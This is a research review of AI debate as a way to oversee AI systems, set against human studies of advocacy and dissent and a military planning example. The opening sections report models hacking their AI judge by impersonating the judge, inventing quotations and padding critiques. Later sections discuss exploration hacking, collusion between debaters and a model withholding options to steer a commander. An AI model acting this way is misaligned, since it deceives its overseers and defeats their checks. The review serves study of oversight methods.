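Alice soon learned to fool the judge when she worked alone. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She wrote comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. By 30 per cent of the way through training, she did this in about 90 per cent of her answers. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

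With Bob in the game, the reliability of the judge's verdicts stayed roughly constant for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. It peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 for the baseline and 77.3 for training on the right answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two, which was less than five percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the lack of a later decline more important than the higher peak. Somebody training a model on tasks without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop.

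They pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs, and had only one run with the right answers. They also warn that their statistics overstate the certainty that debate peaked higher, because the analysis treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Debate training also overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. Alice followed the instruction at first, but she learned during training to ignore it and reached about the same peak accuracy. An instruction to promote the convoy might lose its effect in the same way, provided it was present during training and the judge usually preferred better plans. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, and they did not try it on a model that had learned to mislead through earlier training.

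### A critic that won by writing more

In the first version of the game, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Accuracy collapsed in these early runs, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's shorter account on the team's blog, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones, which stopped the collapse. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will hack the judge by default unless something restrains it, but they accept that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

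Even with the limit, Bob did not become a reliable adviser. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded anything, because he got no reward for it. Some of his objections identified steps Alice had skipped, but others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and wrote in capitals. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the judge's weakness.

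Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest Bob because they discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. His job is to put her under as much pressure as possible. A headquarters could likewise train a planning system against a critic and then show the commander only the system's list. If the commander instead kept the critic as an adviser, that adviser would have been trained to attack every plan, good or bad.

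Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time as Kenton and colleagues. They also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, and their proposer's answers became more accurate. But their critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues think the results differed partly because Wells and colleagues used easier problems. Their model could already solve most of these, so they limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Kenton and colleagues' proposer also improved, and their critic behaved in much the same way before its word limit, so the rules of the game may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems.

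The two experiments leave uncertain how much of the benefit comes from rewarding the critic. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice produced results no better than the baseline, and they conclude that training the two together is essential. But they also cite Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by generating many attempts and keeping the best. In that work, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic to win added little. That would fit the third view, that having a critic check the answer matters more than rewarding it for winning.

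Knowing the right answer was not enough for a critic to persuade the judge either. In a separate trial, the researchers rewarded Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whichever side it favoured. He improved only slowly, although another version of Bob learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. An opponent that knows about the barges could have similar trouble convincing a commander who has already chosen the convoy.

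In a preliminary trial, the researchers showed the judge two of Alice's solutions, with no critic, and rewarded the one it preferred. Alice hacked this judge faster than she hacked the ordinary baseline, because its preferences depended on more than correctness. A commander who picks from a list without hearing criticism is making the same kind of comparison. Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. A planning system might likewise learn to use confident wording, which helps every plan, more readily than it learns about a particular river, which matters to only a few.

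No critic in these experiments had to name a better alternative. Each mathematics problem had one right answer, and Bob won by discrediting Alice's answer. Debaters had even less freedom in the earlier *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where they argued for assigned answers to two-choice reading questions and so could not learn to propose a third.

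A training run aimed at omitted options would need a different question, such as whether any feasible plan is better than the best on Alice's list, with a reward for Bob if he names one. Alice should then learn to include the barges, because leaving them out would lose her points. That penalty would apply only if Bob found the barges and the judge believed him, and if Bob is a copy of Alice, he may share her blind spots. The judge is also a weak point. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that judges without special training are easy to exploit even on mathematical word problems, where ordinary wrong solutions fooled them.

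### What a safety argument would have to assume

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists what would have to be true before a developer could rely on this kind of training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI research assistant that might sabotage research inside an AI company. They make four claims: training has brought the system close to its best possible play in the debate game, a system playing that well is nearly always correct, continued training keeps it that way in use, and the few remaining errors can't do serious harm.

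The first claim requires that the system has not held back during training, which Buhl and colleagues call "exploration hacking". In one form, much like both advocates keeping quiet about the barges, a debater might avoid a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about, so training never has a chance to reward it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn of a related danger, that two systems that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training earlier, with models that don't yet collude.

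Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system has not held back, but they suggest ways to test for this. One is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Bob can't lower her score by much, she was probably not holding back. A headquarters could freeze its planning system and train an opponent to find better plans than the ones listed. If the opponent kept finding them, the planning system would have missed or withheld good options.

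The second claim depends on a debate procedure that defeats obfuscated arguments and on good human judgment, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be among the hardest parts. For the procedure, they have in mind prover-estimator debate, which is useful only for stable arguments. Small models largely failed to learn it in Guan and Hou's trial.

The wording of the check also matters. In the sketch, the final debate is about whether the assistant's report contains any untrue claims. Buhl and colleagues concede that this might miss claims that are true but misleading. It would also miss the omission of the barges, because every statement about the convoy, the airdrop and the two-day wait could be true. They suggest also debating whether the report is informative, and debating the assistant's steps while it works. In a headquarters, that would mean debating how the system chose which kinds of transport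 to consider.

They do not claim that anyone could make the full argument today. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises the broader objection that AI safety cases of this kind often justify a system after developers have built it. Established safety engineering uses safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

Of these claims, the last two fit military planning worst. Buhl and colleagues limit their sketch to uses where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before the developers retrain the system, and they exclude questions that depend on value judgments. A research assistant can produce a bad paper and learn from the correction, but the garrison's commander may have only one chance to send supplies and has to make a value judgment in weighing lives against time.

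## Do opposing advocates find options that others miss?

If the economists are right, two partisans will search harder than one neutral investigator. Psychologists and management researchers have run experiments on opposing advocates since the 1970s. Some counted the facts advocates found, and others counted how often people picked the best of the options they already had. Only a few counted new options, which a commander needs when the list leaves out the barges.

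### Law students buying facts

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested the claim that lawyers who fight for a client uncover more evidence than lawyers who serve the court. In the study, 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a criminal case. Zemp had knocked his friend Adams to the floor of a tavern and thrown an object at him, and Adams had stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had used more force than self-defence allowed.

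The students investigated by buying facts from the experimenter. They had five chances to buy, each extra fact cost more points than the last, and they believed that their remaining points would partly determine their pay. Half were "client-centred", representing one of the two men and expecting to earn more if he won. The others, who were "court-centred", had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. Lind and colleagues also told each student the opposing attorney's role, and controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side.

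Client-centred students searched harder than court-centred students only when most of the facts were unfavourable to their client. When 25 per cent of the facts were favourable, client-centred students bought an average of 26 facts, compared with about 20 for court-centred students. When 50 or 75 per cent were favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Client-centred students who had a weak case and expected a client-centred opponent bought the most facts, 27.5 on average. Students with a strong case in the same kind of contest bought only 17. The two averages add up to 44.5 facts, compared with 42.5 for the equivalent court-centred students. The extra effort by students with weak cases may therefore have added little to the total, because those with strong cases did less, although this drop could be due to chance.

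The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Court-centred students passed on roughly the mix they had found, while client-centred students left out almost everything that hurt their client. Lind and colleagues paired the students to see what mix of evidence would reach a judge under each system. The table tracks one side's share of the favourable facts. In the mixed system, only that side has a client-centred attorney.

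| Share favouring this side among the facts found | Share reaching the judge: both court-centred | Mixed | Both client-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 25% | about 33% | about 36% |
| 50% | about 50% | 60% | about 50% |
| 75% | about 75% | 88% | about 64% |

The two partisans' selections cancelled out when the evidence was balanced, but when it was uneven, the contest made the weaker side look stronger than it did in the evidence the students had found. That helps a judge if the early evidence was unrepresentative. For example, if the first three reports about the river came from its worst stretch, an advocate who looks for better ones will correct the picture. But if the whole river is bad, the same search makes it look better than it is.

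Partisans did not give the judge more facts. Pairs of client-centred students presented between 18 and 19 different facts on average, and pairs of court-centred students presented about 20, a difference that could easily be chance.

Client-centred students also held back slightly less of the unfavourable evidence when they expected a client-centred opponent. Lind and colleagues suspected that these students, eager to win, had mistaken some damaging facts for helpful ones. In a 1977 review, Diamond and Zeisel offered another explanation, based on what lawyers do. Criminal defence attorneys often raise a client's record themselves, because they expect the other side to reveal it and think it will do less damage if they mention it first. An advocate for the convoy might mention the bridge within range of enemy guns for the same reason.

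Lind and colleagues counted new facts from a stock the experimenter had prepared. Nobody could add an option, because the only question was whether Adams had acted lawfully. Their result gives some reason to expect that an advocate for the airdrop would look harder for evidence once it was losing to the convoy, but no reason to expect that advocate to consider the river unless the rules let it win with a different plan.

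### Fairer comparisons with ordinary procedure

Diamond and Zeisel reviewed *Procedural Justice*, the 1975 book in which Thibaut and Walker presented this experiment, and thought the extra searching might depend on each student having only one case. A real public defender with a weak case might seek a plea bargain and spend the time on another client who could win. Diamond and Zeisel saw this as a flaw in the experiment's design rather than a limit of laboratory research, since an experimenter could easily give students several cases. An AI advocate that handles several disputes on a fixed computing budget could also abandon the hardest ones.

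Diamond and Zeisel's main reservation was that the experiments exaggerated the difference between legal systems. In European courts that English speakers call "inquisitorial", opposing lawyers also suggest evidence, and they can question witnesses once the judge has finished. Diamond and Zeisel called some of the experimental versions parodies. Outperforming an extreme version does not show that partisans would outperform a real court. For the same reason, a headquarters should compare opposing AI advocates with a competent staff that already criticises its own plans, as well as with one unquestioned system.

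In a companion experiment from 1972, students acting as judges heard 50 statements about a similar fight, half favouring each side. The researchers had led some of them to expect guilt, and this expectation affected their verdicts less when two opposed speakers presented the statements than when one speaker presented them all. Damaska objected in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* that the students had no evidence to assess, only statements that they apparently had to accept as true. Nor had anyone established the right verdict, so the students who resisted their bias might have been the ones who got it wrong. Everyone heard the same 50 statements, so the experiment did not test whether opposed speakers discover more than one speaker does.

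Damaska also saw that both parties to a trial can have an interest in keeping the same information from the judge. He thought the nonadversary system probably gives the court somewhat more information, because an official agency gathers the evidence and normally hands over everything it finds. He allowed that this information might be less reliable.

### Criticism and counterplans in management groups

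Management researchers have concentrated on two ways of organising disagreement. In devil's advocacy, somebody criticises the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, somebody must also produce a counterplan, and the group debates the two. Cosier considered this requirement the fundamental difference between the methods, and suggested that criticism alone might bring the same benefits. In the garrison example, a devil's advocate could stop after criticising the convoy plan, while a planner using dialectical inquiry would have to propose an alternative, which could be the barges but could just as well be the airdrop.

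Most experiments measured the quality of groups' recommendations. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with simply seeking consensus. Groups that used either procedure made better recommendations and brought out better assumptions, with dialectical inquiry producing the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, used new data to investigate why the two procedures led to better recommendations. Only groups that used one of the procedures outperformed the average of their own members.

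The ranking of the two procedures varies between experiments. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. This time devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, but the groups using it took longer to generate their plans. These experiments provide little direct evidence about new options. An assumption such as "supplies must travel by road or air" is closer to a factual claim than to a plan, although someone who questions it may well think of sending supplies by river.

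According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. This is evidence about choices, and it does not establish that anyone found an option others had missed.

Two other experiments did count options. In the first, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), Schwenk asked people to produce alternative strategies for a company. Some had an expert's report, some had devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, and some had no help. Written devil's advocacy led to more alternatives than written dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. It also reduced the influence of the expert's report on people's final recommendations.

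However, the people with no help generated more alternatives for the company's separate functional areas than those who had received the written criticism or watched the dialectical inquiry or the expert on videotape. Any prepared material, including criticism, may therefore narrow part of the search. A commander who wants ideas from the staff should probably collect them before anyone reads the AI system's list.

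In the second experiment, Valacich and Schwenk (1995, *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*) found that groups using devil's advocacy developed and considered more alternative solutions than groups using dialectical inquiry or an expert's proposal. They also selected a better recommendation. Groups that communicated by computer considered more alternatives than groups that met in person, but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

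Plain criticism led to more alternatives than a required counterplan in both experiments, although only the counterplan forces anyone to name an alternative. This may be because a counterplan turns the discussion into a choice between two plans, while criticism leaves people with a problem they still have to solve. These experiments are the best evidence from people that organised opposition can lead to new options. They are weaker evidence about whether it prevents omissions, because a longer list of ideas may still lack the best one.

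### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

In those experiments, the researchers supplied the opposition. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Nemeth describes the experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer over eight rounds. One member was an accomplice who typed the same prepared arguments in every group, so only what the others believed about the accomplice varied.

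In one condition, the accomplice appeared to be a sincere dissenter. In the other three, the experimenter had asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate, and the group did not know the accomplice's real opinion, knew the accomplice privately disagreed with the arguments, or knew the accomplice believed them. Afterwards, each participant listed as many solutions to the problem as they could.

People who had faced the sincere dissenter listed more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced a devil's advocate. Whether people knew the devil's advocate's real opinion, and what that opinion was, made no measurable difference. Even a devil's advocate who was known to believe the argument had less effect than a dissenter who had not been asked to argue. Nemeth suggests that people treat someone who is playing a part differently, partly because they cannot hope to change that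 person's mind.

This experiment counted new options produced by the listeners rather than the advocate. Nemeth's account gives neither the sample sizes nor the number of extra solutions people listed, so the size of the benefit is unclear. It also compares two kinds of dissenter without including a group that heard no dissent. The result is therefore compatible with Valacich and Schwenk's, since assigned criticism can help more than an expert's unchallenged proposal and still help less than sincere disagreement.

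An AI advocate with an assigned side is plainly role-playing. If commanders respond as Nemeth's participants did, an AI system told to oppose the convoy will stimulate less thought about other plans than an officer who really doubts it. A headquarters could ask the second system for its preferred plan before giving it a side to argue. If it recommended the barges, the commander could truthfully be told that it had done so before being assigned a side. It is unknown whether people would treat that as sincere disagreement, and they might be wrong to, because a system's first answer can depend heavily on how the request is worded.

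### When each person holds part of the answer

Sometimes the best option is on the list but nobody can see that it is best. Suppose three officers must choose between the convoy and the barges. All three know the same three facts in favour of the convoy. Each also knows two facts in favour of the barges that the others don't. If every fact counts equally, each officer prefers the convoy, by three facts to two. Together, however, they know six facts in favour of the barges and only three in favour of the convoy, so the barges are the better option.

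Psychologists call a situation a hidden profile when a group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know separately. Groups spend most of their time discussing what everyone already knows, and they usually choose the option that those shared facts favour.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) tested whether assigned advocacy would help in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*. They divided 84 students in Munich into 28 groups of three and gave each group four decisions with three options each, such as which apartment to rent or which applicant to hire. In the first three decisions, the full set of facts gave the best option nine strong points and three weak ones. But each student saw only three strong points and three weak ones for the best option, and six strong points and two weak ones for the worst. In a trial with complete information, at least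 18 of 20 people had picked the best option in every case.

Half the groups discussed the options freely. In the others, each member argued for one option for three minutes, then switched to another and then to the third. The rotation was meant to keep members from identifying too closely with one option and to give every fact a chance to come up. If the only person who knows about a cracked bridge defends the convoy throughout, they have no occasion to mention the bridge.

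The advocacy groups raised more facts than the free-discussion groups. They mentioned 44 per cent of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38 per cent in free discussion, and 76 per cent of the shared facts, compared with 69 per cent. They also improved with practice, mentioning 37 per cent of the individually held facts in the first decision and 49 per cent in the fourth. The free-discussion groups showed no such rise.

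Their decisions did not improve significantly. Across both kinds of group, only 7 per cent of the hidden-profile decisions were correct, compared with the third expected from random choice. No group picked the best option unless at least one member had preferred it from the start. The groups could handle the task when nothing misled them, since 89 per cent chose correctly in the fourth decision, where each member's facts already pointed to the best option.

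Greitemeyer and colleagues traced the failure to opinions people formed before the discussion. In 74 of the 81 hidden-profile decisions that they could classify, the group chose what most of its members had favoured at the start. In a 2003 experiment they describe, people read a written discussion containing all the facts. Most people who had already formed a wrong preference kept it, because they judged the facts supporting it more credible and important. Most people who read the same discussion without a prior preference chose correctly.

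This experiment is especially useful here because it counted facts and choices separately. With 14 groups in each condition, it had only about an even chance of detecting a moderate improvement in decisions, so advocacy may have helped a little. The hidden profiles were also severe, since the favourable points that could have revealed the best option were all scattered among the members. Even so, the experiment shows that raising more facts need not change the decision. A commander who has already settled on the convoy could hear good new evidence for the barges and give it too little weight. Hearing the advocates before forming a preference might prevent this.

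Real disagreement may work better than assigned advocacy in this task too. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups whose members disagreed before the discussion were more likely to find the best option, even when no member had initially favoured it. But disagreement over a fixed set of options cannot add a missing one, such as the barges.

### When the advocate is an AI system

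In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu, Li and Yin tested a language model as devil's advocate. Groups made decisions with the help of an AI recommendation, while the language model argued against either that recommendation or the majority's opinion. Arguing against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on it. The study tested how people use advice they have already received, and the language model did not have to find a better option.

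The experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues counted correct judgments or solutions. They did not count options that a critic had added, so the case that AI advocates find omitted options still depends largely on experiments with people.

Nemeth's result should carry over relatively well to AI debate, because it concerns how people respond to a dissenter, and the commander is still a person. The extra searching by law students with weak cases depended on what they expected to gain. An AI system trained to win might learn the same habit, but someone would have to test this. The devil's advocacy experiments carry over least well, because they counted ideas from several people with different memories and work experience, and two copies of one AI model do not differ in that way.

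Even AI models from different companies can be more alike than they seem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI and human grades on 5,003 items, including judgments of essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Two of the AI systems, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, return only a probability for each permitted answer. The others, language models from three different companies, reason in words before they answer. Such different designs might be expected to produce different mistakes.

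The language models mostly made the same errors as Jev and the Decider. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 48 per cent. More expensive models from the same three companies made these errors too. Sending Jev's or the Decider's doubtful cases to a language model therefore added little. Even with the best possible rule for choosing those cases, accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than that of the best single system.

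Rao and Callison-Burch also cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Other work they cite found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A headquarters that buys the two strongest models on the market may therefore get less variety than it expects. However, another study they cite found that panels of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias.

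This evidence concerns wrong grades, not missing options. The systems may also agree partly because they interpret the grading instructions one way and the human graders interpret them another. Systems have far more room to differ when listing plans than when choosing a grade, but two lists can differ in every item and still omit the same option. For example, one system might list a convoy, an airdrop and a two-day wait, while another lists a night convoy, helicopters and gliders. The commander would see six different plans and might reasonably conclude that the search had been wide, even though neither list included a plan that used the river.

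### Why copies can leave out the same plan

Two copies of a model given the same request and data are equally likely to propose any given plan, because they have the same training. They can still produce different lists, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the model proposes the barges in 2 per cent of its attempts, adding a second copy raises the chance that at least one copy proposes them to about 4 per cent. Fifty independent attempts would raise it to 64 per cent, though someone would then have to notice the barges among all the other plans. More attempts would not help if the model never proposes the barges because its database contains no boats.

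Copies can also share an aim. If a model withholds the barges to promote the convoy, its copy may do the same, even when assigned the role of opponent. The copy could raise minor objections to the convoy, lose the debate, and never mention the barges. More attempts would not help much either, because each copy would have the same reason to leave them out.

New instructions are the easiest remedy, and they work best when a model could produce a plan but rarely does. Asking one copy for a plan that uses neither roads nor aircraft might raise the chance of hearing about the barges from 2 per cent to near certainty. But whoever writes the instruction must first notice, as George's custodian was meant to, that there are options besides roads and aircraft. Instructions also cannot supply a missing record of the barges, and a model that is hiding a plan may not follow them.

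Of these changes, using a model from another company is the most useful against deliberate steering, provided the two companies' models do not happen to favour the same plan. The second model may have learned from different material and may not share the first one's aims. Changing the model does not remove restrictions outside it, however. In Goecks and Waytowich's design, a unit could receive only two kinds of order, so a different language model connected to the same program would have had the same limit.

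Different data can fill the gap most directly when the first system has no information about the boats. The second system could have the river authority's register, for example, or reports from local engineers. But giving each system different records can create a hidden profile, where neither has enough evidence to recommend the plan. One may have a record of the barges while only the other has data showing that rain upstream will raise the river by nightfall. Pooling all the records at the start would solve that problem but might make the two lists more alike. The systems could instead write their lists separately, exchange records, and then revise the lists before anyone argues for a plan.

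## Do judges choose better after hearing an AI debate?

Even if one advocate names the barges, the commander still has to choose them over the convoy, and hearing good evidence may not be enough. In the experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues, groups that brought out more facts did not make significantly better decisions. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether debate improves choices, usually by assigning each debater a side and counting how often the judge picks the right answer.

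### Keeping the text from the judge

Parrish and colleagues reported the first results in two 2022 papers. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection of questions. Each question was about a science-fiction story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In each turn, a debater could quote up to 250 characters of the story, and the software marked the quotations as genuine. The judge could question both sides and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In the consultancies run for comparison, the consultant's answer had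 a 50 per cent chance of being right.

Judges were right in 84 per cent of the debates and 74 per cent of the consultancies. Some questions were ambiguous or faulty, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5 per cent. In a typical debate, judges saw only 3.5 per cent of the story.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time after a debate and 80 per cent after a consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated the same quotations. It was also unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer as a consultant. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time in those cases, compared with 74 per cent when it defended the right answer.

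Khan and colleagues (2024) then found that debate between language models helped judges who, again, could not see the text. The human judges in that study were right up to 88 per cent of the time, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). A study by Kenton and colleagues (2024) included tasks on which nothing was hidden from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate on those tasks did not consistently beat a judge who simply answered the question, and sometimes made the judge worse.

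These results make sense if debate helps mainly by giving the judge information. A judge who can see everything the debaters see gains only their reasoning, and may reason about as well alone. A judge who can't see the text learns something from every genuine quotation, and a debater who leaves out a passage that weakens their case can expect the opponent to quote it. A commander with a one-sided option list is closer to the judge who can't see the text, because the AI system has read the transport records and the commander hasn't.

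Michael and colleagues also worked out why judges went wrong, and the reason was often missing evidence. In 52 per cent of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. With two debaters, the most common fault was that the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story, which happened in 46 per cent of the mistaken verdicts. An opponent makes it harder to leave out the depth gauge reading, but the opponent still has to find it and see why it matters. Each percentage is based on only about two dozen mistakes.

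Judges also caused some errors themselves by ending debates too early. A quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A commander short of time might well stop early too.

### Claude Opus 4.5 before human judges

Carro and colleagues tested stronger debaters on 507 people in five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and the printing of human organs. One statement in each pair was true, though no outside expert checked the statements. For example, readers had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded exploratory research into them and then lost interest.

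Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, each argued for one of the two statements over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. Some participants chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read one debate and answered again. Others exchanged messages with a Claude Opus 4.5 consultant instead of reading a debate.

| | Participants | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before and after |
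|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 to 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 57 to 73 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and the small decline after consultancy was not. People who talked to a consultant ended up much more confident without becoming more accurate. Only 172 of the 507 participants were in these two groups, so the comparison is less firm than readers might assume from the total. Most of the others read a debate and then joined a group discussion.

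Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 per cent before the debate to 58.4 per cent afterwards, which could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest, based on the similar final scores, that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, but the results are too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. If the benefit did carry over, a commander who heard a debate about the barges might also judge the next river plan better.

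### Did the debate group simply have more room to improve?

The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, which weakens the comparison. Suppose a debate only confused its readers, so that everyone guessed afterwards. Accuracy would move to about 50 per cent in both groups, which would look like a gain for the debate group and a slight loss for the consultancy group. Comparing only the final scores doesn't settle the matter either. They differ by about nine points, and with groups of this size a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

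The groups differed partly because of who was in them. Carro and colleagues had also asked each participant a general question, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. People who got this wrong made up almost half of the debate group and 40 per cent of the consultancy group. Of these people, 20 per cent in the debate group started with the right answer to the specific question, compared with 37.5 per cent in the consultancy group.

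A fairer comparison separates the people who were right at first from those who were wrong. Of the 38 people in the debate group who were right at first, four changed to the wrong answer, compared with 18 of 41 in the consultancy group. If the 38 had been guessing, about 19 would have changed. If the consultancy group had changed their minds at the debate group's rates, their accuracy would have risen from 51 to about 63 per cent. So the difference in initial accuracy probably doesn't explain the result, although the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

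### People who already held a view

Rahman and colleagues had used a similar design on a subject where opinions are stronger. Their 68 American participants judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. One copy of GPT-4o argued for each claim and another argued against it, both using scientific sources, and participants could question them. GPT-4o also acted as the consultant in the comparison condition.

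Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debate but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. Consultancy lowered it by more than seven points among people with mainstream views and raised it by five among sceptics. This is why debate's lead over consultancy was larger among people with mainstream views (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points, which was not significant).

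Rahman and colleagues report the percentage of sessions in which an answer changed, while the other paper reports the percentage of people whose answer changed.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
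| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

People corrected wrong answers about as often after consultancy as after debate. Debate did better because fewer people gave up a right answer. That would help a commander who already favoured the barges and might be talked out of them, but the garrison's commander starts out preferring the convoy.

However, the consultancies in these experiments were more helpful than a one-sided option list would be, because the consultant argued for the truth about half the time, while a system that left the barges off its list will not argue for them. The closest match in the data is a session in which the consultant supported a wrong answer that the judge already held. Rahman and colleagues recorded 90 such sessions, and the judge found the right answer in 17 (19 per cent). After a debate, judges who started out wrong found it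 45 per cent of the time. This is probably the best evidence from these studies that an opponent could help the garrison's commander, if the opponent argues for the barges. But the comparison was made after the fact, and the sessions were not independent, since each participant judged several claims.

People who were confident in a wrong answer were harder to correct. Debate corrected a third of those who started out more than 70 per cent confident, compared with about six in ten of those who started out less than 40 per cent confident.

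### Longer speeches and technical language

A debater can also gain votes by changing the style of an argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models argue about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had thought guilty. Judges read the debate but not the story. Each debate had two speeches describing the case, two accusations and two rebuttals. The debaters were told not to invent facts.

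For each story, Liu and colleagues produced one ordinary debate and 16 versions in which one side used a rhetorical technique, which made 68 debates in all. They tested four techniques:

- *Anchoring*: the debater keeps returning to the facts it presented first and builds everything else around them.
- *Fallacies*: the debater relies on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two possibilities.
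- *Jargon*: the debater uses legal or forensic language that adds no substance.
- *Verbosity*: the debater uses many more words, along with an extra supporting reason.

Each technique helped the accuser of the culprit in half of its versions and the accuser of the innocent suspect in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the technique from the effect of being right.

After people who read too fast or failed a simple check were excluded, 369 participants remained, and each judged one debate. The techniques shifted judgments towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker's suspect was chosen by 66.9 per cent of readers when the first speaker used a technique, and by 49.7 per cent when the second speaker did. Estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity,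 but none was statistically significant alone because only about 75 people saw each technique.

In an ordinary debate, these techniques would probably have an effect smaller than 8.6 points, because Liu and colleagues screened the manipulated debates before showing them to people. They tested each debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. But training advocates to win selects for persuasive wording in much the same way, so the screened debates may be a reasonable guide to what trained advocates would produce.

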